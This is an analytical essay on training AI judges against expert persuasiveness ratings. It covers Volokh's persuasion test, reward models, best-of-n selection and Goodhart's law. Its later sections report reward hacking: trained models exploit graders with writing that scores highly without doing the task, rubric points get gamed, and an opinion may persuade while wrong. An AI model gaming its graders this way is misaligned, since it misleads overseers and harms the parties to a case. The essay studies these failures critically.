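# Training AI judges to maximize evaluators' persuasiveness ratings

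## The persuasion test and how it becomes a training target

An adjudication model is an AI system that decides a legal case and writes the opinion justifying the result. Before a court or an arbitration service hands disputes to one, somebody has to find out whether it judges well. This is difficult because many legal disputes have no answer key, and good lawyers disagree about how they should be decided. One way to test the model is to show experts opinions written by it and by human judges, without revealing who wrote which, and count how often each author's opinions persuade them.

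In *Chief Justice Robots*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) made this proposal as a thought experiment about when people should accept an AI judge. At the time he could still write that software might never manage a legal argument of any complexity. A developer who wants to sell an AI judge could also use the proposal for training, because the experts' verdicts add up to a score, and developers improve modern AI systems largely by training them to score higher. How that training affects the quality of the judging is much less clear. Most of the evidence comes from outside law, from language models that answer questions, write summaries or argue about short texts.

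### The Modified John Henry Test

Volokh takes the name from the folk song about a steel-driver who raced a steam drill and died after beating it. In the general version of the test, a program competes against, say, ten average performers in some field on the same ten tasks. If nobody can measure the results objectively, a panel of about ten experts judges them without knowing which contestant is the computer. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer. A majority or supermajority of the panel might be enough to decide this, depending on how cautious the adopter wants to be.

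The bar is deliberately set at the level of the people an AI judge would replace, just as a self-driving car is useful once it matches ordinary drivers. The comparison group depends on the job, so an AI candidate for the Supreme Court would have to match experienced appellate judges, and beating the average applicant for a state trial court would not be enough.

Volokh introduces the persuasion test with lawyers before applying it to judges. Imagine a business that wants software to write its briefs. It could hire ten lawyers to write ten briefs each, have the software brief the same issues, and pay ten retired judges to report which briefs persuade them most. Few people would object to measuring persuasion there, since clients pay brief-writers to persuade. He then argues that a program able to do this already has most of what it needs to be a judge. It can write the best available opinion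 for each possible result, and it needs only one more module, which compares two opinions and predicts which is more likely to persuade. Courts would first use the program as a staff attorney, drafting opinions for a human judge to sign. If judges almost never had to revise the drafts, and if the program's opinions persuaded a panel at least as often as human judges' opinions do, courts could let it decide cases.

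That last comparison is the persuasion test. A persuasiveness rating is a panel member's recorded judgment of how far an opinion persuaded them that its result is right. The program has to give reasons to receive a rating, and Volokh doubts that an AI judge issuing decisions without reasons would ever be credible.

He uses persuasion as the criterion only for questions of law and for applying law to facts. To test fact-finding, he would show the program and several experienced judges recorded testimony from cases where the testers are confident of the truth, perhaps because irrefutable evidence turned up later, and compare how often each gets the facts right.

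### Why persuasion and not correctness

Volokh finds correctness hard to use as a test because people disagree about what is fair, wise or legally right, and even one person will often grant that several outcomes are defensible. Legal Realists, who doubt that legal rules dictate single right answers, would distrust any project that needed one. But anyone who reads an opinion can report whether it persuaded them to agree with the result, including the judgment calls behind it. A persuasion test therefore accommodates all the competing standards without anyone having to choose among them. Courts already work like this in a sense, since the side that persuades the judge wins the lawsuit.

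To pass the test, an argument must lead the panel member to agree with it. Praise for its craft is not enough, because lawyers often call an argument persuasive while remaining unpersuaded by it. *Chief Justice Robots*, a part of the draft posted on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that the decision to use AI judges should depend mainly on the empirical question of whether their opinions reliably persuade the evaluators the public has picked.

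An obvious worry is that the AI could manipulate its evaluators. Volokh addresses this under the heading "Persuasion Anxiety", citing Cicero and Jane Austen in support of the worry, and gives two replies. First, retired judges have spent decades resisting trained persuaders, so they should be good at spotting arguments that make legal sense and discarding improper appeals to emotion. Second, if a panel of such judges is persuaded, its members have come to accept the reasoning, and he suggests that no one can reasonably demand more of an opinion drafter.

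The factual claim about retired judges is plausible, but the experience he relies on is with human advocates, usually with an opponent present who had every reason to point out flaws in their arguments. A panel member reading a single polished opinion has no opponent to point out its flaws.

When an opinion persuades a panel of evaluators, their agreement is evidence that the result is legally correct only if the panel judges that kind of opinion reliably. Volokh acknowledges that evaluators have hidden biases and fall for fallacies. He answers that the people who choose human judges have the same weaknesses, and that without an objective measure, the best anyone can do is pick trusted evaluators and see who persuades them. This answer is fair when the candidates are lawyers who formed their habits over a career without seeing the panel's scores, but it is less convincing when the candidate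 is a program that its developer can adjust in response to those scores, thousands of times if necessary.

### The formula in the footnote

Volokh gives his decision procedure as a formula in a footnote. Let R be the set of results available in a case. For each result r, let M(r) be the most persuasive opinion for that result, and let P(o) be the persuasiveness of an opinion o to a particular body of evaluators. Then, in slightly plainer notation than his:

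chosen result = the r in R with the highest P(M(r))

and the system issues M(r) for that result as its opinion.

In a hypothetical case with three possible results, the best opinion for the tenant would persuade six members of a ten-person panel, the best opinion for the landlord would persuade seven, and the best opinion for sending the case back to a lower court would persuade four. Under the persuasion test, the landlord wins because the best opinion for that result would persuade the most panel members.

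Computing M(r) requires a second search. To find the most persuasive opinion for the landlord, the system has to look through all the opinions it could write for the landlord and take the one with the highest P. It then does the same for the tenant and compares the two scores. This amounts to searching every opinion for every result and issuing the most persuasive one. The law affects the outcome only through its effect on P. Volokh says openly that the AI judge's job is to choose the result for which it can write the most persuasive explanation, and that the explanation need not be a true account of how the system got there. He thinks human judges are in much the same position, reacting first and explaining afterwards.

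So this design already optimizes against the panel before anyone has trained a model on the panel's ratings. A developer could apply this procedure to an ordinary language model, and the output would be whatever scores highest with one particular set of readers. That yields good judging only if those readers find the best argument for the correct result more persuasive than the best argument for any wrong result. Most people mean something weaker when they say that experienced judges can recognize a good opinion. A reader may be very good at telling ordinary sound opinions from ordinary weak ones and still do badly with the most convincing opinion that a tireless writer can produce for the wrong side.

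The system cannot convene ten retired judges every time it compares two drafts, so it needs a way to estimate P. Volokh calls this the "likely persuasion meter". If the meter is sound, he says, then by hypothesis the judge who reads the winning draft will adopt it. He says little about how to build one, but machine learning has a standard method.

### From ratings to a trained model

In the test as Volokh sketches it, the program and ten humans each handle ten cases, producing 110 opinions. If all ten panel members read every opinion, the developer gets 1,100 ratings. That is plenty for deciding whether a program has passed but few for training, since developers of general chatbots have commonly used tens of thousands of human judgments or more. Hiring retired judges to read more opinions would be expensive.

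The developer can ask for ratings in two formats. A panel member can read one opinion and record whether it persuaded them, as the persuasion test requires, or read two opinions on the same case and say which is more persuasive. Comparisons tend to be easier for people and more consistent than scores, so they are common in AI training. But a reader can prefer one opinion to another without being persuaded by either, which is similar to the gap between praise and agreement that Volokh wanted to close.

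Next the developer fits a reward model, a second model that predicts the evaluators' ratings so that training can draw on far more of them than people could supply. The usual way to fit one to comparisons is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The reward model reads an opinion and gives it a single number, its score s. For two opinions A and B on the same case, the probability that a panel member prefers A is

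Prob(A over B) = exp(s(A)) / [exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))]

which depends only on the difference between the scores. With equal scores the probability is 50 percent. If A is ahead by one point it is about 73 percent, and with a lead of two points about 88 percent. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the choices that panel members actually made come out as probable as possible. In practice the developer minimizes the average of

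−log Prob(preferred opinion over rejected opinion)

over all the recorded pairs. Each pair nudges the preferred opinion's score up and the rejected one's down, and the nudge is largest where the reward model had confidently predicted the opposite. For plain yes-or-no ratings a close relative works, with the probability that an opinion persuades set at 1 / [1 + exp(−s)].

During fitting, the reward model learns about good and bad opinions only from the panel's choices, which add to whatever the underlying language model already contained. Nobody gives it a separate statement of the law. The reward model is almost exactly the component that Volokh described as a module for comparing two opinions.

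With a reward model in hand, the developer can improve the adjudication model in several ways. Reinforcement learning is the best known. The adjudication model writes an opinion, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the adjudication model's internal weights so that high-scoring kinds of opinion become more likely next time. The loop runs many thousands of times, with no human reading most of what passes through it. Developers usually add a brake, so that the quantity they maximize looks like

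average score − β × (distance from the original model)

where the distance measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started, and β sets how much that movement costs. The whole sequence, from human ratings through reward model to reinforcement learning, goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Best-of-n selection is simpler. The developer leaves the weights alone, has the model write n candidate opinions, and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. If one draft in ten would clear some high bar of predicted persuasiveness, the best of sixteen independent drafts has a 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81 percent, chance of clearing it. The procedure in Volokh's footnote is best-of-n selection with candidates on every side of the case. Volokh also imagines a machine, Judge Robby, that might generate millions of possible opinions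 and use an algorithm to check each one against the binding precedents. If a developer made Robby screen for predicted persuasiveness instead, Robby would be doing best-of-n selection against the panel with millions of candidates.

Prompt revision is even simpler. A developer rewrites the model's instructions (adding, for example, "address the losing party's best argument first"), collects new ratings, and keeps the version that did better. Developers may not think of this as training, and they may never build a reward model, but the process still selects for persuasiveness, though more slowly and with a human choosing what to try next.

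### Correctness, the rating and the predicted rating

Three quantities are often confused at this stage. Correctness means that the law and the record support the result and reasoning, as judged with full information and ample time. The panel's rating is what its members record after reading. The reward model's score is a prediction of that rating. In AI research, a proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what researchers want. The rating is a proxy for correctness, and the score is a proxy for the rating.

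A reward model can predict fairly well whether an opinion will persuade a panel, even when the opinion is unsound. In an invented example, an opinion rests on a precedent and quotes it accurately, but leaves out a later decision that overruled it. The reward model predicts that nine of ten panel members will be persuaded, and eight are. When those eight are shown the later decision, seven change their minds.

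The difference between nine and eight is prediction error, which the developer can reduce by collecting more ratings, especially on opinions like this one, and refitting the reward model. The other error is harder to fix. A thousand more ratings from readers who miss the overruling decision would only train the reward model to predict their approval more accurately. To find the mistake, someone has to check the opinion against something other than the panel's first reaction.

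The example does not need a theory of legal truth, though Volokh might object that it brings back the "correct answer" he had good reason to avoid. The seven readers who changed their minds applied their own standard both times, and by that standard their first answer was wrong. In hard cases, where well-informed lawyers with plenty of time would still disagree, correctness is better thought of as a range. Within that range his argument holds up, because persuasiveness may be the only thing left to judge an opinion by. The argument is much weaker for errors that the same experts would disown once they saw them.

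### Taking the test once and training against it

Volokh compares promoting an AI judge to a law firm making an associate a partner. Before the promotion, a partner reviews each of the associate's briefs. Afterwards, the firm relies on a single overall judgment of the associate instead of reviewing each brief, so that judgment matters a great deal.

How well a persuasiveness score measures legal reasoning depends on whether the developer trained the model on the panel's ratings. If the developer built the model without seeing any of those ratings, a high score is decent evidence of sound reasoning, because the panel consists of legal experts and sound reasoning is a likely reason for an opinion to persuade them. If the developer trained the model on that same panel's ratings, the score may be high because the reasoning improved or because the model learned other ways to persuade these readers,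 and the score looks the same in both cases. With enough of this training, the rating can keep rising while the quality it was meant to measure stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimization.

Holding back some cases and panel members for the final test helps a little. The new cases would expose a model that had memorized answers, and the new panel members would expose one that had learned the quirks of particular people. Neither would reveal a weakness that experienced lawyers share, because the new panel would have it too.

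Commercial developers are likely to end up somewhere in the wide range between taking the test once and fully training on it. In the brief-writing version, Volokh expects the software company to pay for the test, a credible outside body to run it, and the retired judges to receive a flat fee. This guards against a bought panel, but a company that fails can still change something and try again. If a mediocre program has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, and the company submits twenty versions whose luck is independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 percent. The company then ships the version that passed. An adopter would want to know how many attempts preceded the pass and what the developer learned from each.

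In his introduction, Volokh singles out the practical dangers of hacking and the exploitation of unexpected glitches in the AI judge. In both, outsiders find weaknesses in the program. Training on ratings could instead lead the developer's own optimization to find weaknesses in the panel, even if no one intended it to.

### Adjudication systems in use

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers private dispute resolution, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025, starting with two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone. According to its announcement, *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025), developers trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards, refined it with expert-labelled examples, and gave it a library of structured legal prompts. The consulting firm McKinsey, whose AI arm QuantumBlack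 helped build the system, adds that lawyers and dispute specialists annotated more than a thousand past cases, and that the builders turned how arbitrators break down a claim into prompts and software agents.

The system is trained mostly to imitate past arbitrators' decisions and experts' labels of arguments and evidence. It will copy the arbitrators' mistakes along with their good sense, but imitation does not reward an opinion for persuading its reader.

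During testing, construction attorneys and arbitrators gave continuous feedback on every phase of the process, according to the American Arbitration Association (AAA). The AAA's video episode on the system's governance, *AI Arbitrator*, features arbitrators from the pilot whose candid comments helped refine how the system identifies claims, evaluates evidence and explains its analysis. Refining the explanations is the closest thing in the AAA's publicity to tuning on persuasiveness. If developers reworked the explanations until arbitrators found them convincing, that would be a mild form of prompt revision against an expert panel. Comments such as "you missed the second claim" would instead be ordinary corrections of content. In a later interview article, *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, the AAA's chief information officer mentions carefully engineered prompts and continuous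 performance scoring but doesn't give the formula for the score.

None of these accounts mentions training on persuasiveness ratings or a reward model fitted to them. Announcements written for customers seldom describe training objectives, so the omission is only weak evidence that no such training took place.

Fortuna Arbitration, a smaller competitor, discloses more about its engineering. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025) presents the company's private arbitration service, Arbitrus, and lists "human-drive reinforcement training" among its components. That phrase could cover ratings of whole opinions or of something much narrower, and it does not by itself establish training on persuasiveness. In their own trial, Gandall and colleagues had Arbitrus decide 100 synthetic disputes. They graded the opinions for hallucination, completeness and groundedness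 (whether a valid and relevant source supports the answer), which are closer to measures of correctness than of persuasiveness. They report no hallucinations, no incomplete responses and two ungrounded sources.

Gandall and colleagues also suggest that an opinion on a complicated case might strike readers as lacking deliberation if it arrives after thirty seconds. If that is right, a developer training on persuasiveness ratings could raise the score by holding the opinion back for a day, without changing a word of the legal reasoning.

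According to the American Arbitration Association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, a human arbitrator still edits, finalizes and issues every award. The service now takes commercial as well as construction cases, though *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, noted that the system had not yet issued its first award as of March 2026. Each case that does go through leaves a draft and a record of what an expert did with it. An arbitrator who signs a draft unchanged has, in effect, given it a high persuasiveness rating, so a developer could train on these records without convening a panel. Unlike a panel member who sees only the opinion, the arbitrator has the parties' documents, but also has a reason to finish quickly, since the service sells speed and lower cost. Volokh's staff attorneys would earn their promotion on the same signal, by writing drafts that judges almost never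 revise.

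## Why optimizing a rating weakens its link to correctness

A developer who trains an adjudication model on experts' reactions assumes that opinions that persuade experts are more often legally correct than those that don't. This is probably true of the opinions human judges have written so far, but it may not hold for the new ones a trained model writes.

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed the same problem in monetary policy: a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers start using it for control. People now call this Goodhart's law and usually quote a later, blunter version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

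*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms by which optimizing a metric can weaken its link to a goal. In the paper's model, a regulator has a goal but can act only on a metric that stands in for it, typically by keeping the options that score above some threshold. For an AI judge, the regulator is the developer or the court that adopts the program, the goal is correctness, and the metric is the persuasiveness rating.

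### Four ways for a rating to go wrong

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. An imperfect metric reflects other things besides the goal, so selecting for a high score also selects for those things. Suppose two opinions are equally sound, but one gets a better rating because a panel member who read it once lost a similar case and still resents the ruling. The top-rated opinion in a large batch will usually be a good one that also happened to get favorable readers.

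*Extremal* Goodhart appears when optimization pushes the metric outside the range where anyone has checked it. Human judges who cite more precedents may tend to have done more research. If their opinions cite between five and forty cases, a reward model could learn that every extra citation makes an opinion more persuasive, then give a very high score to an opinion with three hundred. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, because the learned rule was only an approximation. They also describe a change of regime, where the relationship itself is different at the extreme. A panel member might look up a doubtful citation in an opinion with twenty citations, but would be unlikely to check all the citations in an opinion with three hundred.

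*Causal* Goodhart happens when the regulator changes the metric without changing whatever made it informative. Judges who have thought hard about a case often answer the losing side's best argument, so readers take such a passage as a sign of care. A developer can instruct the model to include one in every opinion. The passage then appears whether or not the model weighed the argument, much as a teacher can raise a student's grade without teaching anything. (Writing the passage might also improve the model's reasoning, but the rating would go up either way.)

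In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the metric. For example, a vendor whose customers are mostly landlords might have five programs that all pass the persuasion test, and sell the court the one that rules for landlords most often. The regulator can also create an adversary by paying people to raise the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story in which a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed the snakes. A court that paid developers a bonus for high ratings would create a similar incentive.

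### The best of sixteen opinions

The regressional case is simple enough to work out in numbers. Suppose that

rating = merit + error

where merit is how well the law and the record support an opinion, on a scale where the average draft scores zero. Let merit and error be independent, each following a bell curve with variance 1. Independent variances add, so the ratings have variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. A developer who generates 16 opinions and keeps the top-rated one therefore gets an average rating of 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5.

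To find how much of that is merit, use the rule for bell curves:

expected merit = rating × Var(merit) / [Var(merit) + Var(error)]

When merit and error have equal variances, merit makes up half of the winner's rating on average, or about 1.25. The other 1.25 is error that happened to raise the rating. If the error variance is 3 instead, the ratings have a standard deviation of 2 and the winner's rating rises to about 3.5, but its merit falls to about 0.9 because merit makes up only a quarter of the rating.

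| Opinions generated | Error variance | Winner's average rating | Winner's average merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 6.5 | 1.6 |

The rating overstates the winner's merit in every row, and by more as the search grows, but merit still rises. If bell-shaped, independent noise were the only problem, a developer could keep optimizing forever and the opinions would keep improving, though by less than the ratings suggested.

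*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, treats this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayesian statistics supplies the correction. The correction is the kind of discount used above, which halves a rating if half of it is noise. The discount leaves the winner unchanged when every opinion has the same error variance, but it can change the winner when the variances differ. If the landlord's opinion scores 2.0 with error variance 3, its expected merit is 0.5. A tenant's opinion that scores 1.5 with error variance 1 has an expected merit of 0.75 and should win. To apply the discount, however, the developer has to know the error variances, which they cannot fully work out from the ratings alone.

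### When one large error decides the outcome

When errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are so rare that they hardly matter. Some other distributions have heavy tails, meaning the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Insurance losses are an example, since one hurricane can cost more than years of ordinary claims.

Choosing the highest-rated opinion from more drafts could weaken the link between rating and correctness if a single passage can convince a reader. Suppose one draft in a thousand misquotes the contract in a way that seems to decide the case, and that this adds ten points to its rating. A batch of 16 drafts has about a 1.6 percent chance of containing such a misquotation. A batch of 1,000 has about a 63 percent chance, and if it contains exactly one, that draft will almost certainly get the highest rating, whatever its merit.

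*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers keeping only the draft opinions whose rating exceeds some threshold. It proves that if merit and error are independent and error has a sufficiently heavier tail than merit, the expected merit of the surviving opinions approaches that of an average draft as the threshold rises. This happens because an extremely high rating is far more likely to come from an enormous error with ordinary merit than from any other combination. If the errors are independent but have light enough tails, and merit has no upper limit, expected merit instead grows without bound.

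They also show that the usual penalty for moving away from the original model can fail to prevent this. Developers commonly measure that distance with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the probabilities that the new and old models assign to the new model's outputs. If errors are heavy-tailed, a model can write exactly as before in nearly every case and, very rarely, produce an opinion with an extremely high score. Its average score can then be arbitrarily high while its KL divergence stays close to zero.

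In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), the tail of the error also determines whether the law takes a weak form, where over-optimizing is useless for the true goal, or a strong form, where it does harm. Much of this work assumes independence for convenience, but *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a version without that assumption.

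Kwa and colleagues found that the scores two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts were mostly close to a bell curve, which suggests that those models' errors are light-tailed. They add that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case that heavy tails can produce. Panel votes are bounded, because a panel of ten can cast at most ten votes for an opinion. A reward model's raw score has no such limit, so a developer would be safer maximizing the predicted share of persuaded readers. Even then, a right opinion and a wrong one get the same rating if both persuade all ten members.

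### How tuning can reverse a result

Kwa and colleagues say that error and merit do not seem to be independent in practice. A particular reason to doubt their independence in adjudication is that an author gains more from omission, emphasis and clever framing when defending the wrong result, because the opinion has to work around the record. An opinion for the correct result can usually rely on the record, which also limits how much stronger the opinion can get.

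In a hypothetical case, the best opinion for the correct result has a predicted persuasiveness rating of 7.0 out of 10, and the best opinion for the wrong result has 6.0. Under Volokh's rule, the system issues the more persuasive opinion, so it decides correctly. The developer then tunes the model on persuasiveness ratings. The opinion for the correct result gains 0.5, mostly from better organization, because the record limits what else the model can add. The opinion for the wrong result gains 2.0. The ratings are now 7.5 and 8.0, so the system decides the case wrongly.

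The law and the facts have not changed, but both opinions have become more persuasive. If the gains come evenly during training, the two ratings meet at about 7.3 when training is two-thirds complete, and the wrong side wins after that. The rating of the opinion that the system issues rises throughout, from 7.0 to 7.3 to 8.0. It rises four times as fast after the reversal, because the issued opinion now comes from the side with more room to improve. A developer who tracked only that rating would conclude that training had just started to work.

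A result reverses whenever the wrong side's extra gain from tuning is larger than the correct side's initial lead. If the correct side had led by three points, the same tuning would not have changed the result. Tuning would therefore cause errors mainly in cases where a good lawyer could make both sides sound plausible, including some with a right answer that a careful reader would find.

The example assumes that optimization helps the wrong side more. It could instead help the correct side more if a panel of experts notices weak arguments and marks them down, and it would then correct some mistakes. Which happens more often depends on what human evaluators reward, and finding that out requires experiments with them.

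### The curves of 2022

The best-known early measurements of over-optimization come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans to compare pairs of answers to general instructions. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models on up to 90,000 of those comparisons, optimized language models against the proxies, and measured how the gold score changed.

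The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α is roughly how fast the true score improves at the start and β is how strongly over-optimization pulls it back. The values of α and β differ between the two methods. Setting the derivative to zero gives the turning points. Best-of-n selection peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β), and by twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

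For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can convert a turning point into a number of drafts. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.25 (made-up values), the peak would come at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which means choosing among about 150 drafts. Each additional draft would improve the expected result up to that point and worsen it afterward. Gao and colleagues fitted their best-of-n formula to data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000.

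They explain the two coefficients with the mechanisms above. Regressional noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but simple noise can't make the gold score fall, as the 16 opinions showed. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, where optimized answers have moved outside the range on which the proxy was trained. Larger proxy models had smaller β, and more comparisons generally helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. Volokh's panel gave 1,100 ratings, which is in that range, although a rating is not quite the same unit as a comparison.

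These models are several generations old, and the exact coefficients can't be used to decide how many legal opinions to generate, but curves of the same shape have appeared elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, so omitting that model does not avoid the problem.

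Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the part that the 2022 curves left unclear, which is how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly like

√min(log M, K)

The reasoning is similar to that for the 16 opinions. Comparisons show which of the compared answers are good, and the best of M candidates improves only with the square root of log M, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit on improvement by about 40 percent. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the original model adds risk without benefit. Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidates per question. The square-root-log curve fitted well, even when random noise reversed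 a third of the labels.

They have not yet tested this formula with human preferences. If it holds for people, ratings from a panel of ten retired judges allow only a little useful optimization, and a developer who trains hard on a few thousand ratings will mostly exploit mistakes in the reward model. But the gain in this formula is in what the graders like, and not necessarily in correctness.

### Training against an imitation of the grader

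In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent version of the gold-standard experiment that separates two failures that matter for an AI judge. Their gold-standard grader was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored answers to general instructions from 0 to 9. They trained smaller graders, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate its scores on about 164,000 examples. They then used reinforcement learning to train three language models to score highly with the smaller graders, and had the gold-standard grader score the models' answers to 1,000 new instructions. The gold-standard grader corresponds to the panel in the persuasion test, and the smaller grader corresponds to the reward model.

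The smaller graders imitated the gold-standard grader well. The 14-billion-parameter grader reached about 88 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Yet every language model trained against such a grader became over-optimized. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the grader used in training, while their gold-standard scores rose for a time and then fell sharply.

Liu and colleagues tried several remedies, but none prevented the collapse. Larger graders delayed it and allowed a higher peak beforehand. The researchers also had the gold-standard grader write a rubric, a list of specific things to check, for each instruction, and agreement rose to about 90. They also tried penalizing KL divergence at four strengths.

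They also trained graders to write out their reasoning before giving a score. These graders first learned from the gold-standard grader's written reasoning. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader agreed with the gold standard about 86 percent on the same scale, slightly less than the large grader without reasoning. The models trained against it nevertheless scored very high with the gold-standard grader too, so the problem seemed solved if one looked only at the scores.

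When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the most successful model had learned to exploit the gold-standard grader with a way of writing that earned high scores without doing what the instructions asked. It wrote this way consistently in more than 100 examples they inspected. Rewriting the grader's instructions to target the weakness did not help. On a public benchmark with a different AI grader, GPT-4.1, the same model also beat a much stronger baseline model in about 90 percent of creative-writing comparisons.

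In the runs with plain graders, the trained models exploited differences between the imitation and the original, so checking with the original exposed the failure. The reasoning graders predicted more accurately what the original would reward, including what it would reward by mistake, so checking with the original exposed nothing. A more accurate reward model for an AI judge may therefore make failures harder to detect. A judge that has only learned to exploit the reward model's errors will fail the persuasion test when real experts read its opinions, but one trained on an accurate prediction of those experts' ratings could pass because of their blind spots.

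The experiment also undermines the normal practice of choosing the reward model that agrees best with the panel on a held-out set of opinions. In Liu and colleagues' results, reward models with nearly the same agreement led to very different trained models, because agreement on ordinary answers is weak evidence of how a reward model will score the unusual answers that optimization finds.

### Brakes, early stopping and checklists

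The KL penalty did not help much in these experiments. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like stopping training early. For a given distance from the original model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) came to a similar conclusion about medical advice. A stronger KL penalty restored the quality of the answers only at the point where the model had stopped learning.

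Stopping early is reasonable if the developer can tell when to stop. In the invented case above, any point before two-thirds of the way through training would be early enough, but the developer couldn't tell that from the ratings. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in real training runs. They trained models on medical and scientific questions with an AI grader and checked the answers with a panel of three stronger AI models. When the training grader was weak, its scores kept rising until the end of training or close to it, although the panel's scores had peaked in the middle. On a separate medical benchmark, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

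Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that needs no outside grader. They show the model the checklist, let it write answers, and then measure how much less probable those answers are under the same model without the checklist. This gap narrows as the model learns the checklist's criteria. When the gap stopped narrowing, the panel's scores had usually stopped rising too, and the signal and the scores always peaked within 100 training steps of each other. Nobody has tried this with legal opinions, and it would detect disagreement with the checklist's intent only if the checklist were good.

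Checklists look like a promising remedy for law because so much of judging consists of required steps, such as stating the right standard of review, addressing every claim and citing the controlling statute. Each item is easier to verify than overall persuasiveness, but the total is still a proxy, and models learn to score points. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of newly "met" criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent, with no upward trend.

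The rubric remained flawed even with better grading. With the strong grader, AI judges that followed the medical rubric preferred the trained model's answers on about 86 percent of questions. When the same models judged the answers overall, without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on about 78 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 percent of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, because it is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead.

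*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the decline in its model's answers to a rubric that adds up points. During training, the 4-billion-parameter model's rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model could miss the one decision that mattered, such as sending a patient to hospital, and make up the points with easy advice. Grouping the rubric's criteria, so that a group counted only if all of its items were met, raised the score on the physicians' criteria to about 35, still far below the initial 54.1.

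Law has the same structure. A claim filed after the limitation period fails however strong its merits, but a rubric that adds up points would let good paragraphs on the merits make up for the late filing. Developers should probably write legal rubrics with gates instead of sums. In the medical experiments, though, neither gates nor better graders removed the incentive to add material that scores well.

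### From AI graders to a human panel

Whoever produces the ratings, keeping the highest-rated of many opinions will favour those that were overrated, and a panel of ten retired judges will overrate some. The collapse in gold scores is also likely to carry over, because a reward model trained on the panel's ratings will be wrong about unusual opinions, and training will favour the ones it overrates. The persuasion test offers some protection, because the final examination uses the real panel rather than the reward model.

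Other parts of the evidence transfer less well. The gold standard in every one of these experiments is an AI model, and the answers are medical advice, essays and similar text, never legal opinions. AI graders sometimes accept things that a retired judge would reject outright, so the weakness that Liu and colleagues found may not exist in human evaluators. A human panel will also start to discount a rhetorical trick after seeing it in forty opinions, while a fixed grader never does. And a developer can query an AI grader millions of times, but can get that many ratings from a human panel only by using a reward model to predict them.

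Gao and colleagues state that their setup leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what people actually want. For an AI judge, that is the gap between persuading the panel and being right. The curves show how a model can fail to satisfy its graders, so on their own they cannot show how often a model writes a wrong opinion that satisfies expert lawyers.

A panel's bias damages training when a model can exploit it by changing what it writes, as with a preference for long opinions or for landlords. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), another study of checklist training, points out that a fixed bias only shifts a grader's scores by a constant, which cannot make true quality fall while the scores rise. A panel that rates every opinion one point too high is therefore harmless for training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats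 a grader's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and describes the failure as training that raises the bias term while true quality stalls or falls.

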